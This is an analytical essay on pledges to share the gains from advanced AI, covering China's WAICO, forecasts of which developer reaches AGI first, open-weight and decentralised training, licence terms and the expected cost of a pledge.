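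A reliable figure for what either company spent on its pledge is hard to find. Tencent reports spending on its social programmes in its accounts, but neither company appointed an outside body to certify the total. The campaign also became less prominent once China's economy slowed in 2022. A large headline sum is therefore weak reassurance for anyone hoping for a share of a Chinese company's AI gains.

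Still, the episode shows that if Tencent or DeepSeek built advanced AI, the state could ask for a contribution whether or not the company had promised one. The state would decide how much to ask for and whether anyone outside China received any of it.

### Influence or redistribution?

Many outside observers think China offers access to AI mainly to gain influence. Chatham House sees China's diplomacy as dependent on cheap, capable models, because countries that use them have more reason to listen when Beijing proposes rules. WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Countries that adopt Chinese standards will probably find it easier to buy other Chinese products.

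Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, says WAICO looks mostly like a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects it to give Beijing a group of supporters at the United Nations and new openings for Chinese AI. CEIAS also consulted Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. He worries that members will come to treat state control of information as normal.

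China's officials and their supporters offer a different account. The state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as a step towards making AI a public good for everyone. Xi has said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Tsinghua CISS (2026), from a research centre at Tsinghua University, treats the 5,000 training places as a step towards more equal development.

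Real evidence supports this account. People can download the models without joining WAICO or agreeing with Beijing about anything, and they can keep using them if relations worsen. Cheap models transfer value from developers to users, and García Herrero's point about thin profits suggests that this costs Chinese companies money. Many governments evidently want what is on offer. At WAICO's first summit, Iran asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

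That request also suggests that WAICO does not yet guarantee its members affordable computing power, since Iran would otherwise have less reason to ask for it. Blablová notes that little is known about how the organisation will work or who will fund it, and that it may or may not lead to real projects.

The two explanations are compatible, because governments often give foreign aid both to help people and to win friends. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare sharing AI benefits to foreign aid as a form of rivalry between great powers. They add that it could matter more than aid, because fewer countries can supply AI, leaving recipients with fewer alternatives. Dennis and colleagues point out that a powerful country could use such help to pressure the countries receiving it.

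A better test is whether China keeps letting its companies release their best models after they have taken the lead, when sharing means giving up more. If it does, the case for real redistribution will be much stronger. For now, China's sharing is better explained by a desire for influence, because it has been most generous with things that also help its companies win users abroad and has offered no share of the profits.

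### What the United States offers

The American government has been selling its AI more than giving it away. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications, with federal financing for buyers and sellers. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials have justified promoting American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets, so China is not alone in having strategic reasons for such efforts.

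The United States also restricts foreign access to advanced chips through export controls. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasts this approach with WAICO's open one. This comparison suits Beijing, but Blablová makes a similar point more cautiously. She thinks rapid changes in American policy, including short-lived licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, might make China look like the more predictable partner.

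In 2024 the Biden administration announced a partnership with American technology companies that together committed more than $100 million to improving access to AI in developing countries. That is tiny next to the windfall people hope to share, and it came with no claim on future profits.

For a country such as Kenya, which belongs to WAICO, Chinese models are probably the more useful offer today, because Kenyan companies can download them and adapt them to local languages. If advanced AI makes its owners enormously rich, the American companies' pledges might be worth more. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund could spend money in Kenya, although neither has to. China has no comparable fund.

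## How likely is it that the first to build advanced AI has promised nothing?

It is slightly more likely than not, according to the most relevant public forecast. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, combines its users' answers into one set of probabilities. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025, and 78 people had answered it by June 2026. At that point Metaculus gave these chances:

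| Developer | Chance of being first | Company-wide sharing pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 33.1% | No |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 21.6% | Yes |
| Two smaller options combined | 8.4% | Counted as no |
| Other | 10.5% | Counted as no |

Anthropic and OpenAI together have a 48.0% chance of being the first to build advanced AI, which leaves 52.0% for developers that have promised nothing. Alphabet accounts for nearly two-thirds of that uncommitted share, so a pledge from Alphabet would reduce it to 18.9%. Chinese laboratories, governments and start-ups that don't exist yet make up the rest.

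Counting SpaceX as a signatory makes less difference. Even if its subsidiary xAI held the whole 8.4% that goes to the two smaller options, the uncommitted share would still be 43.6%. SpaceX has also promised only about 1% of its shares.

A single company's pledge can raise coverage a lot, though. Before Anthropic committed shares in October 2026, OpenAI was the only one of the three favourites with a company-wide pledge. On the June figures, Anthropic's announcement raised coverage from 21.6% to 48.0%.

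A rough way to allow for the size of each pledge is to multiply each company's chance of being first by the fraction of its shares it has promised. OpenAI's 26% stake for its foundation contributes 5.6 percentage points, and the 5% in Anthropic's fund contributes 1.3. On average, about 7% of the first developer's shares would be set aside for the public, or about 11% if Anthropic's founders and employees keep their own, looser promises.

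### How far to trust the forecast

The forecast comes from a small group of 78 volunteers, and it has changed over time. In November 2025, when 61 people had answered, Metaculus gave Alphabet a 35.2% chance, OpenAI 21.5% and Anthropic 17.7%. With today's pledges, those figures would put the uncommitted share at 60.8%. That share fell by almost nine points over the next seven months, mostly because Anthropic's chances rose. By late October 2026, the question had 98 forecasters, so the split has probably changed again.

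The question closes at the end of 2075, so a forecaster who is wrong may not find out for decades and has little reason to update an old answer.

People also disagree about what AGI is. One company might be the first to build a system that matches humans on a set of tests, while another is the first to put such systems to work across the economy. The forecast is mainly about matching humans on tests, but the money probably depends more on putting the systems to work.

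Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, offers a rougher check. In November 2025 its traders on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI (counted together with Microsoft) 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, xAI 10%, Meta 6%, some other company 10% and a government 9%. Everyone except OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had about 59%, very close to Metaculus's 60.8% in the same month. The agreement is partly luck, because the two sites had different favourites. Manifold's traders also disagreed across markets, since The Information found two there with Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, in front.

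### Who leads now, and for how long

The lead in AI changes hands often, which makes it hard to predict which company will build advanced AI first. The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and the lead has changed 17 times since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

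Those changes are between models, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. Epoch AI lists the record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first five, starting in September 2024, were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. OpenAI made four of them and Google made one, so the lead passed between companies only twice.

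Still, the lead does pass between companies, and only some of them have made pledges. In Epoch AI's scores for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead with 154.0, against 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 149.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though the margins of error overlapped. Eleven months later, Anthropic had the best publicly available model on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If advanced AI had arrived in December 2025, its most likely builder would have been a company without a pledge, whereas in November 2026 it would have been one that had signed a pledge.

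Alphabet's 33.1% chance deserves the most scrutiny because the result depends so heavily on it. Alphabet designs its own AI chips and can fund research from a very profitable business, which may be why forecasters favour it. But its models have performed poorly on some measures in 2026. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, fitted trend lines to Artificial Analysis scores in July and found Google already behind the leading Chinese laboratories. If Alphabet's chance were 20%, and the remaining 13.1 points were divided among the other developers in proportion to their current chances, the uncommitted share would be about 43%.

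### New entrants and computing power

Nearly half of Metaculus's probability is now on OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. A forecaster in 2014 could not have named either company. This is a reason to think 18.9% is too low for everyone outside the top three, at least if advanced AI is still a decade away.

It may not be likely, because the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time a newcomer has to catch up. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range of 2028 to 2036. In June the median had been December 2032.

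But newcomers can catch up quickly. xAI started in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 model scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 from that April. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, have also come within months of the leaders.

Training a leading model has become much more expensive since GPT-4, which should make it harder for new companies to join the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and, more speculatively, that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 24 times as many. Xiaomi or a new American start-up would need billions of dollars and a great many chips to train at that scale.

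But the company that uses the most computing power doesn't always get the best model. By Epoch's equally speculative estimate, GPT-5 used about an eighth as much as Grok 4, and it scored higher, at 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4 and came within 2.4 points of it four months later. Matching a level someone else has already reached is much easier, so this is better evidence of how fast followers can be than of who will be first.

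### Could a Chinese laboratory get there first?

No leading Chinese laboratory is known to have promised to share its gains, so if one of them builds advanced AI first, it will almost certainly have made no such promise. Estimates vary a lot on how far behind the Chinese laboratories are.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Its data run to December 2025. By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

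In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the US lead over China at 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

A gap in percentage points differs from a gap in months. When scores can't go above 100, the leaders' scores rise more slowly near the top, and the scores bunch together. Epoch's index has no ceiling and adjusts for the difficulty of each test. The analyst scaling01 compared the two kinds of index on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but four to five months behind on Epoch's. If the trends continued, scaling01 found, Chinese models would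 overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

The time since the leader was where the follower is now also differs from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated the second at roughly nine to 11 months, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the target. That estimate is closer to what matters in a race, though it depends on trends continuing.

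### The case for a Chinese winner

Chinese laboratories get a lot out of relatively little computing power. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, American companies could have spent their money on the wrong thing. Bloomberg's analyst attributes the laboratories' recent gains partly to their researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese-made chips, which would make American export controls less effective over time.

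China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on how Chinese laboratories keep pace, suggests that releasing models sooner could also favour them strongly if AI systems start to improve themselves and need user data to do so.

American companies might also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies should pace AI development, but warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if the slowdown lasted longer than the American lead. If that lead is seven months, a year-long pause would let them pull ahead.

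The benchmarks could also be misleading, because companies choose when to release their models. A laboratory with a breakthrough could keep it private, and a state could order it to.

### The case against

Chips are the biggest obstacle for Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent out advanced chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion on its headline measure. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but that would not fully explain such a large difference.

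In the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat. China's abundant electricity doesn't help much if it has too few chips, and industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity anyway. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian selects evidence to support the essay's argument, but these numbers do make an imminent Chinese lead look unlikely.

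Part of China's progress may come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If they do, it helps them catch up more than it helps them take the lead, because the better model has to exist already. Distillation is also getting harder. Anthropic described new defences against it in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with similar barriers.

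Chinese models have fallen much further behind in the Artificial Analysis scores since the summer. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60 against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the growth in the gap from three points to 18 overstates the real change. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models may now be up to nine months behind.

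CAISI, an American government centre, had already claimed that the gap was widening, and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. The Decoder noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measures showed a roughly constant gap.

Chinese companies may not be pursuing the same goal either. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

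The case against China getting there first is stronger, mainly because it has trailed on Epoch's index for three years and would have to overtake with fewer and worse chips. But it trails by only a few months, and anyone who puts its chance near zero has to be confident that the chip restrictions will hold and that no new method will make them matter less.

If forecasters have underrated China, xAI and other outsiders, the overall estimate changes less than one might expect. The table below varies the outsiders' combined chance of being first and keeps the ratio between Alphabet's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chances the same.

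| Chance that the first is outside the top three | Uncommitted share today | Uncommitted share if Alphabet signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 10% |
| 18.9% (Metaculus, June 2026) | 52% | 19% |
| 30% | 59% | 30% |
| 40% | 64% | 40% |

Raising the outsiders' chances from about 19% to about 40% adds 12 points to the uncommitted share. If Alphabet signed, the share would fall by 24 to 37 points. It would then consist entirely of outsiders, so any error in the estimate of China's chances would change the share by the same amount.

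### Could a government get there first?

Metaculus forecasts of who will develop the first AGI have barely changed. Forecasters put the chance that it will be a government project at 10% in October 2024, 12% a year later and 11% in October 2026, when 97 people had answered. The chance that the developer will be part of a for-profit company went from 89% to 87% over the same two years. On a related question about transformative AI, forecasters gave governments a slightly higher chance, 15%, in July 2025.

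The forecasters do expect governments to get involved. Their median date for the launch of a national AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme is February 2028, more than two years before their median date for AGI itself. They may expect the state to supply money, electricity and security while private companies do the research. If so, a government could have a strong claim on the results even if OpenAI or Alphabet built the system, and a forecast of who builds it first would understate the state's role.

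A government also has a reason to act before anyone builds advanced AI. CNAS recommends that American officials run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

### When the first builder doesn't keep the gains

The forecasts are about who builds advanced AI first, not who wins. For example, OpenAI might build it in 2030 and then lose control of it in any of several ways.

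One is theft. A model's weights are files, and a foreign intelligence agency could copy them without having signed anything. OpenAI would still have its own copy and owe what it had promised, but it would face a powerful competitor that had made no such promise. Theft could also put an uncommitted Chinese company's work in the hands of American signatories. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

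A government might also take over the laboratory. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a state with no pledge takes the gains from whoever is first. Coverage would then fall from 48% to 36%, and getting more companies to sign could not recover the lost quarter.

Fear of being left behind might provoke a rival to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An American lead would therefore not allow the United States to force China to give up its own project. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that beliefs can matter more than facts. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to become unbeatable might sabotage the rival's laboratories, and the first builder could lose its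 lead that way.

The most ordinary possibility is that competitors catch up. Recently, the best model has led its rivals by weeks, and the leading country has led others by months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If Google, Meta and Alibaba all offered systems as good as OpenAI's within a year, they would compete on price, and there might be no windfall to share. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI.

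Forecasters also see a 1% chance that an AI Windfall Clause will have taken effect by then. The figure is low partly because no company has signed one, so it doesn't show that they think a windfall is that unlikely.

The question that matters is therefore who will be first in those cases where the gains do end up concentrated. Let $f_i$ be the chance that developer $i$ is first, and $c_i$ the chance that the gains become concentrated in its hands if it is. If the first builder keeps what it has, the chance that $i$ is the winner, given that there is one, is

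$$p_i = \frac{f_i\,c_i}{\sum_j f_j\,c_j}$$

The table uses Metaculus's forecasts of the chance of being first as the $p_i$ in coverage, and takes the 11% for a government project out of the 18.9% for outsiders. This is approximate because a government and a named company could run a project together. The values of $c_i$ are invented.

| First builder | Chance of being first | Chance that its gains become concentrated (invented) | Share of concentrated outcomes |
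|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | 48.0% | 10% | 41% |
| Alphabet | 33.1% | 10% | 28% |
| A government project | 11% | 30% | 28% |
| Anyone else | 7.9% | 5% | 3% |

A government gets the highest chance of concentration because it can keep a model secret and ban competitors. The last row gets the lowest because it includes Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights and undercut each other on price. Bloomberg's analyst thinks the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030.

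On these assumptions, the uncommitted share rises from 52% to 59%, and the government's portion grows from 11% to 28%. If a government were no more likely than a company to concentrate the gains, the uncommitted share would be about 50%. With the higher figure for governments, the uncommitted share would fall from 59% to about 31% if Alphabet signed. Nearly all of that remainder would be the government's portion, and no company's pledge can bind a government.

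## Who owes anything if advanced AI comes from open-weight or decentralised work?

Probably nobody would owe anything, unless whoever ends up with the money has made its own pledge to share it. A pledge pays out only if somebody made the promise, a court can identify them, and they have profits to pay it from. A company that builds advanced AI and sells access to it is easy to identify and has the profits, so the only question is whether it made a pledge. In open-weight and decentralised work, any of the three conditions can be missing.

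### When a company gives its model away

Suppose Moonshot signs a Windfall Clause, builds advanced AI and publishes the weights. Cloud companies download the model and sell access to it, so Moonshot can't charge much more than they do. Other businesses use it to cut their wage bills, and chip makers sell the hardware needed to run it. A court could easily find Moonshot, but the company might never earn enough to owe anything under the clause. The cloud companies and chip makers might earn a great deal, but they owe nothing unless they have also signed a commitment to share their gains.

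Pledges made in shares have the same weakness. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would probably lose much of its value. So far OpenAI has kept its best models closed and released the weights of weaker ones. Its gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI scored it 140.8 on its Capabilities Index, against 150.0 for GPT-5.

Giving a model away is the most realistic way for gains to escape a pledge, because companies already give away models that people pay to use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025. They think Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are different, and can handle many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Meta, which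 has no pledge, has also returned to open weights. It had kept Muse Spark closed since April 2026 but had released a version called Muse Spark Open by October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model would be the first advanced AI only if its developer overtook the closed laboratories, or if the leading laboratory released the weights of its best model. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test.

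Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates a newer figure by taking an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index, finding the first publicly available closed model that matched it, and counting the days since then. Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each measured the lag in hacking skills.

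| Who measured it | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Ergo (Amazon), the best American one | 177 days |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 4 to 7 months |
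| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag grows every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. AISI found that the gap in hacking, previously six to 10 months, had narrowed.

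The true gap may be larger. Raschka counts only public models, and a closed laboratory may have reached the same score months earlier in private. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be nearly six months behind. But the post also cautions that private tests can make open models look weaker than they are, because testers often use them through outside hosts, which may run them badly.

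An open-weight model can affect a pledge even if it isn't first, though. If Anthropic built advanced AI and an open model matched it six months later, Anthropic would have about that long to charge high prices before customers could switch.

### When volunteers train the model together

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that trains one model across several of its own data centres from a community that trains one over the internet. The company can still sign a pledge, but the community may not be a legal entity that could sign one.

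Training over the internet is difficult because the computers have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Each one uses a different batch of text to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the network combines the results. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the simplest way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

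A method called DiLoCo makes decentralised training feasible. Each computer trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before exchanging data, which cuts traffic between computers by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the size of the network. Training on eight computers gives the results that centralised training would give with about a third less computing power. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre for the same result.

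The company Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The contributors' machines worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging their changes. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model would score about 98 on its index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023.

| Training run | Calculations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest internet-wide runs by December 2025 | Up to 6 × 10²³ |
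| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (a speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Hypothetical: 100 days on a network as large as Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hypothetical: AI hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The largest internet-wide runs used roughly a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier run. They have been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, and if both trends continued they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous amount of computing power. A network the size of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could train something like GPT-4. Only a network on Bitcoin's scale, with about $30 billion of equipment, could match a frontier run. Epoch AI concludes that internet-wide training is unlikely to reach the frontier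 this decade, so this is the least realistic route to advanced AI.

Today's decentralised projects also have companies behind them, including Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research, Nous Research and Covenant AI, that could sign a commitment to share gains and that a court could identify. But if Prime Intellect published the weights of an advanced model, it would, like Moonshot, have a valuable model and little profit. If the network charged for access and divided the income among 100,000 contributors, each contributor's share would be far below any windfall threshold.

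A project run by anonymous programmers would be harder still. A court might treat the participants as a partnership and hold the ones it could identify liable, but they would owe a share of the gains only if they had promised one. The programmers could write the promise into the network's software, so that a portion of every payment automatically went to a charity. That would fail as soon as someone downloaded the weights and ran the model elsewhere. Pluralis's method might avoid this, because it splits the model between contributors' computers, so none of them needs a complete copy. A network built that way could charge for use and set aside a portion for the public if its founders chose to.

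### When a modified copy gets there

Suppose Alibaba signs a pledge and releases an open model in 2028. Two years later, a start-up trains the model further with a new method and builds advanced AI, which it keeps to itself. The start-up earns the windfall, and a court could easily find the company, but it never signed a pledge and may not have existed when other companies were signing theirs. Alibaba did sign, but it promised a share of its own profits, not the start-up's.

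Developers often modify open models. Prime Intellect, for example, made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's open models. More than 800 machines spread across the internet generated attempts at problems, and Prime Intellect trained the model on the best ones.

A modified copy beats the best closed models much less often. The start-up would begin with a model months behind and need a method good enough to make up the difference without a huge training run. It would also need to keep the method secret, since a larger company could apply it to a better model. This is unlikely in any given year, but more likely than a win for volunteers, because a single company with a good idea and some rented chips could do it.

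### Is open release already a form of sharing?

There is a good argument that someone who publishes the weights of advanced AI has already shared it, and that it is a mistake to look for someone who owes more. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century while women and babies died in difficult births. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design for free. It has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

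Volvo didn't need to collect money from anyone or decide who deserved it. An open-weight release works similarly, and it is harder to undo than any of the existing pledges. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns, and Anthropic's board can decline to add shares to its fund, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The comparison is weaker on cost. A carmaker can fit Volvo's seat belt in its own factory, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that analysts think few customers will run it on their own machines. Fortune (2026) notes that companies using open models have to rent chips through cloud providers, so they still pay to use a free model. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in countries with few computers and poor internet access would gain least.

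This matters less for older models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card perform as well as the frontier models of a year earlier or less. A clinic in a poor country might do well with the medical knowledge in last year's model. But a company using last year's model to compete with one using this year's would be at a disadvantage.

Cloud companies and chip makers could also end up with much of the gain if chips are scarce, because chip owners can then charge more and a free model makes their chips more valuable. If chips are plentiful, hosts have to compete on price and the benefit reaches users. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the largest cloud services, and none has a sharing pledge.

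The most serious objection is that access to a model doesn't provide an income. An accountant who loses her job to an open model can download it, but so can her former clients, so she can't earn a living by selling what it does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which is more than an opportunity to benefit. They list releasing models as one of several measures that would probably be necessary, along with free services, government provision and coordinated international action. Open release would do a lot to keep AI cheap, but much less for people who live on their wages.

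### Could a licence carry the promise?

Unlike a pledge, which binds only the company that makes it, a licence can bind whoever uses the weights. In principle, Alibaba could release a model on the condition that anyone who earns more than $1 billion a year from it, or from a modified copy, must pay a tenth of the excess to a public fund. The condition would apply to the start-up in the example above, even though that company didn't exist when Alibaba wrote the licence.

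No leading developer is known to use such a term, but some have used thresholds for other purposes. The best known is in Meta's licence for its Llama models, which had a limit of 700 million monthly users, as someone replying to satvikpendem noted on the forum Hacker News. Companies above the limit needed Meta's permission, but the licence counted users at the time of the model's release, so a start-up that later grew past the limit using Llama would not have needed to ask. The term kept Llama from Meta's biggest rivals and gave the public no share of the gains.

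Moonshot has gone further. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence adds that companies selling access to the model must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months (Willison, 2026). The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

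Reuters reported in August 2026 that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies hadn't settled how to audit usage. If they agree, Moonshot will be using a licence to collect a share of what other companies earn from an open model. A licence meant to raise money for the public would have to do the same, but this money would go to Moonshot, which is preparing to sell shares to investors.

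A public version would have the same gaps as Moonshot AI's terms. A company that used K3 internally to replace 10,000 employees would owe nothing, and neither would a hedge fund that traded with it, because internal use is exempt. A company that built K3 into an app and earned $10 billion a year would only have to display the name. Closing these gaps would require auditing how thousands of companies use a file on their own computers.

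It is also unclear how far a licence extends. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether the Kimi K2 terms would cover someone who used the model to clean data and then trained their own model on that data. He found the meaning of "derivative works" just as uncertain. A start-up that wanted to avoid paying could train a new model on the licensed model's outputs and argue that it had not modified the original.

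Users can also choose a different model. Epoch AI lists Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V3.2, among others, as open without restrictions on use, and their developers can't take back copies that people already have. A sharing term would therefore work only if the model it covered were much better than the free alternatives. A developer with such a model has a strong reason to ask for money for itself, as Moonshot did.

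### Pledges by hosts, and taxes

Hosts could make pledges instead. A Windfall Clause covers all of a signatory's profits, so if Amazon signed one, it would cover Amazon's profits from running Kimi, GLM or a model trained by volunteers. Amazon would not have to prove which model earned what. Reuters describes the big cloud providers as the main way for developers like Moonshot to reach business customers, so a few signatures could cover much of the hosting market.

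Smaller hosts could refuse to sign, and a government or large company could run the model on its own chips. The clause would also miss gains that hosts never receive. If hosts competed hard on price, the profits would go to the businesses that used the models and might be spread across so many companies that none reached the threshold.

Ordinary taxes have no windfall threshold, so they would apply to gains spread across many businesses, but the country that collected the money might keep all of it.

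## Do the developers least likely to win find it easiest to promise?

In theory they do, because they don't expect to have to pay. The record only partly fits the theory, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three favourites to build advanced AI first, have made the largest pledges.

### What a pledge costs the firm that makes it

The expected cost of a pledge to firm $i$ is

$$\text{cost}_i = p_i \times h_i \times s \times W \times (1 - v_i)$$

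Here $p_i$ is the firm's chance of winning, $s$ is the share it has pledged, $W$ is the windfall's value in today's money, and $h_i$ is the chance that somebody can hold the firm to its promise. The last term subtracts the value the firm places on the gift. $v_i$ is 0 if the owners don't care about the cause, and 1 if they would be as happy to give a dollar away as to keep it, in which case the pledge costs them nothing.

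The benefits of signing depend much less on the chance of winning. A firm gains public goodwill, more eager recruits and better relations with politicians soon after it signs, and it keeps most of these benefits even if a rival wins.

In the Windfall Clause example from O'Keefe and colleagues, the payments would be worth about $65 billion in today's money if the windfall arrived. A firm with a 1% chance of winning therefore faces an expected cost of about $650 million, while a firm with a 30% chance faces about $19.5 billion under the same contract. If signing brought each firm $1 billion in goodwill, the first would have an expected gain of $350 million and the second an expected loss of $18.5 billion. Only firms with less than about a 1.5% chance of winning would sign.

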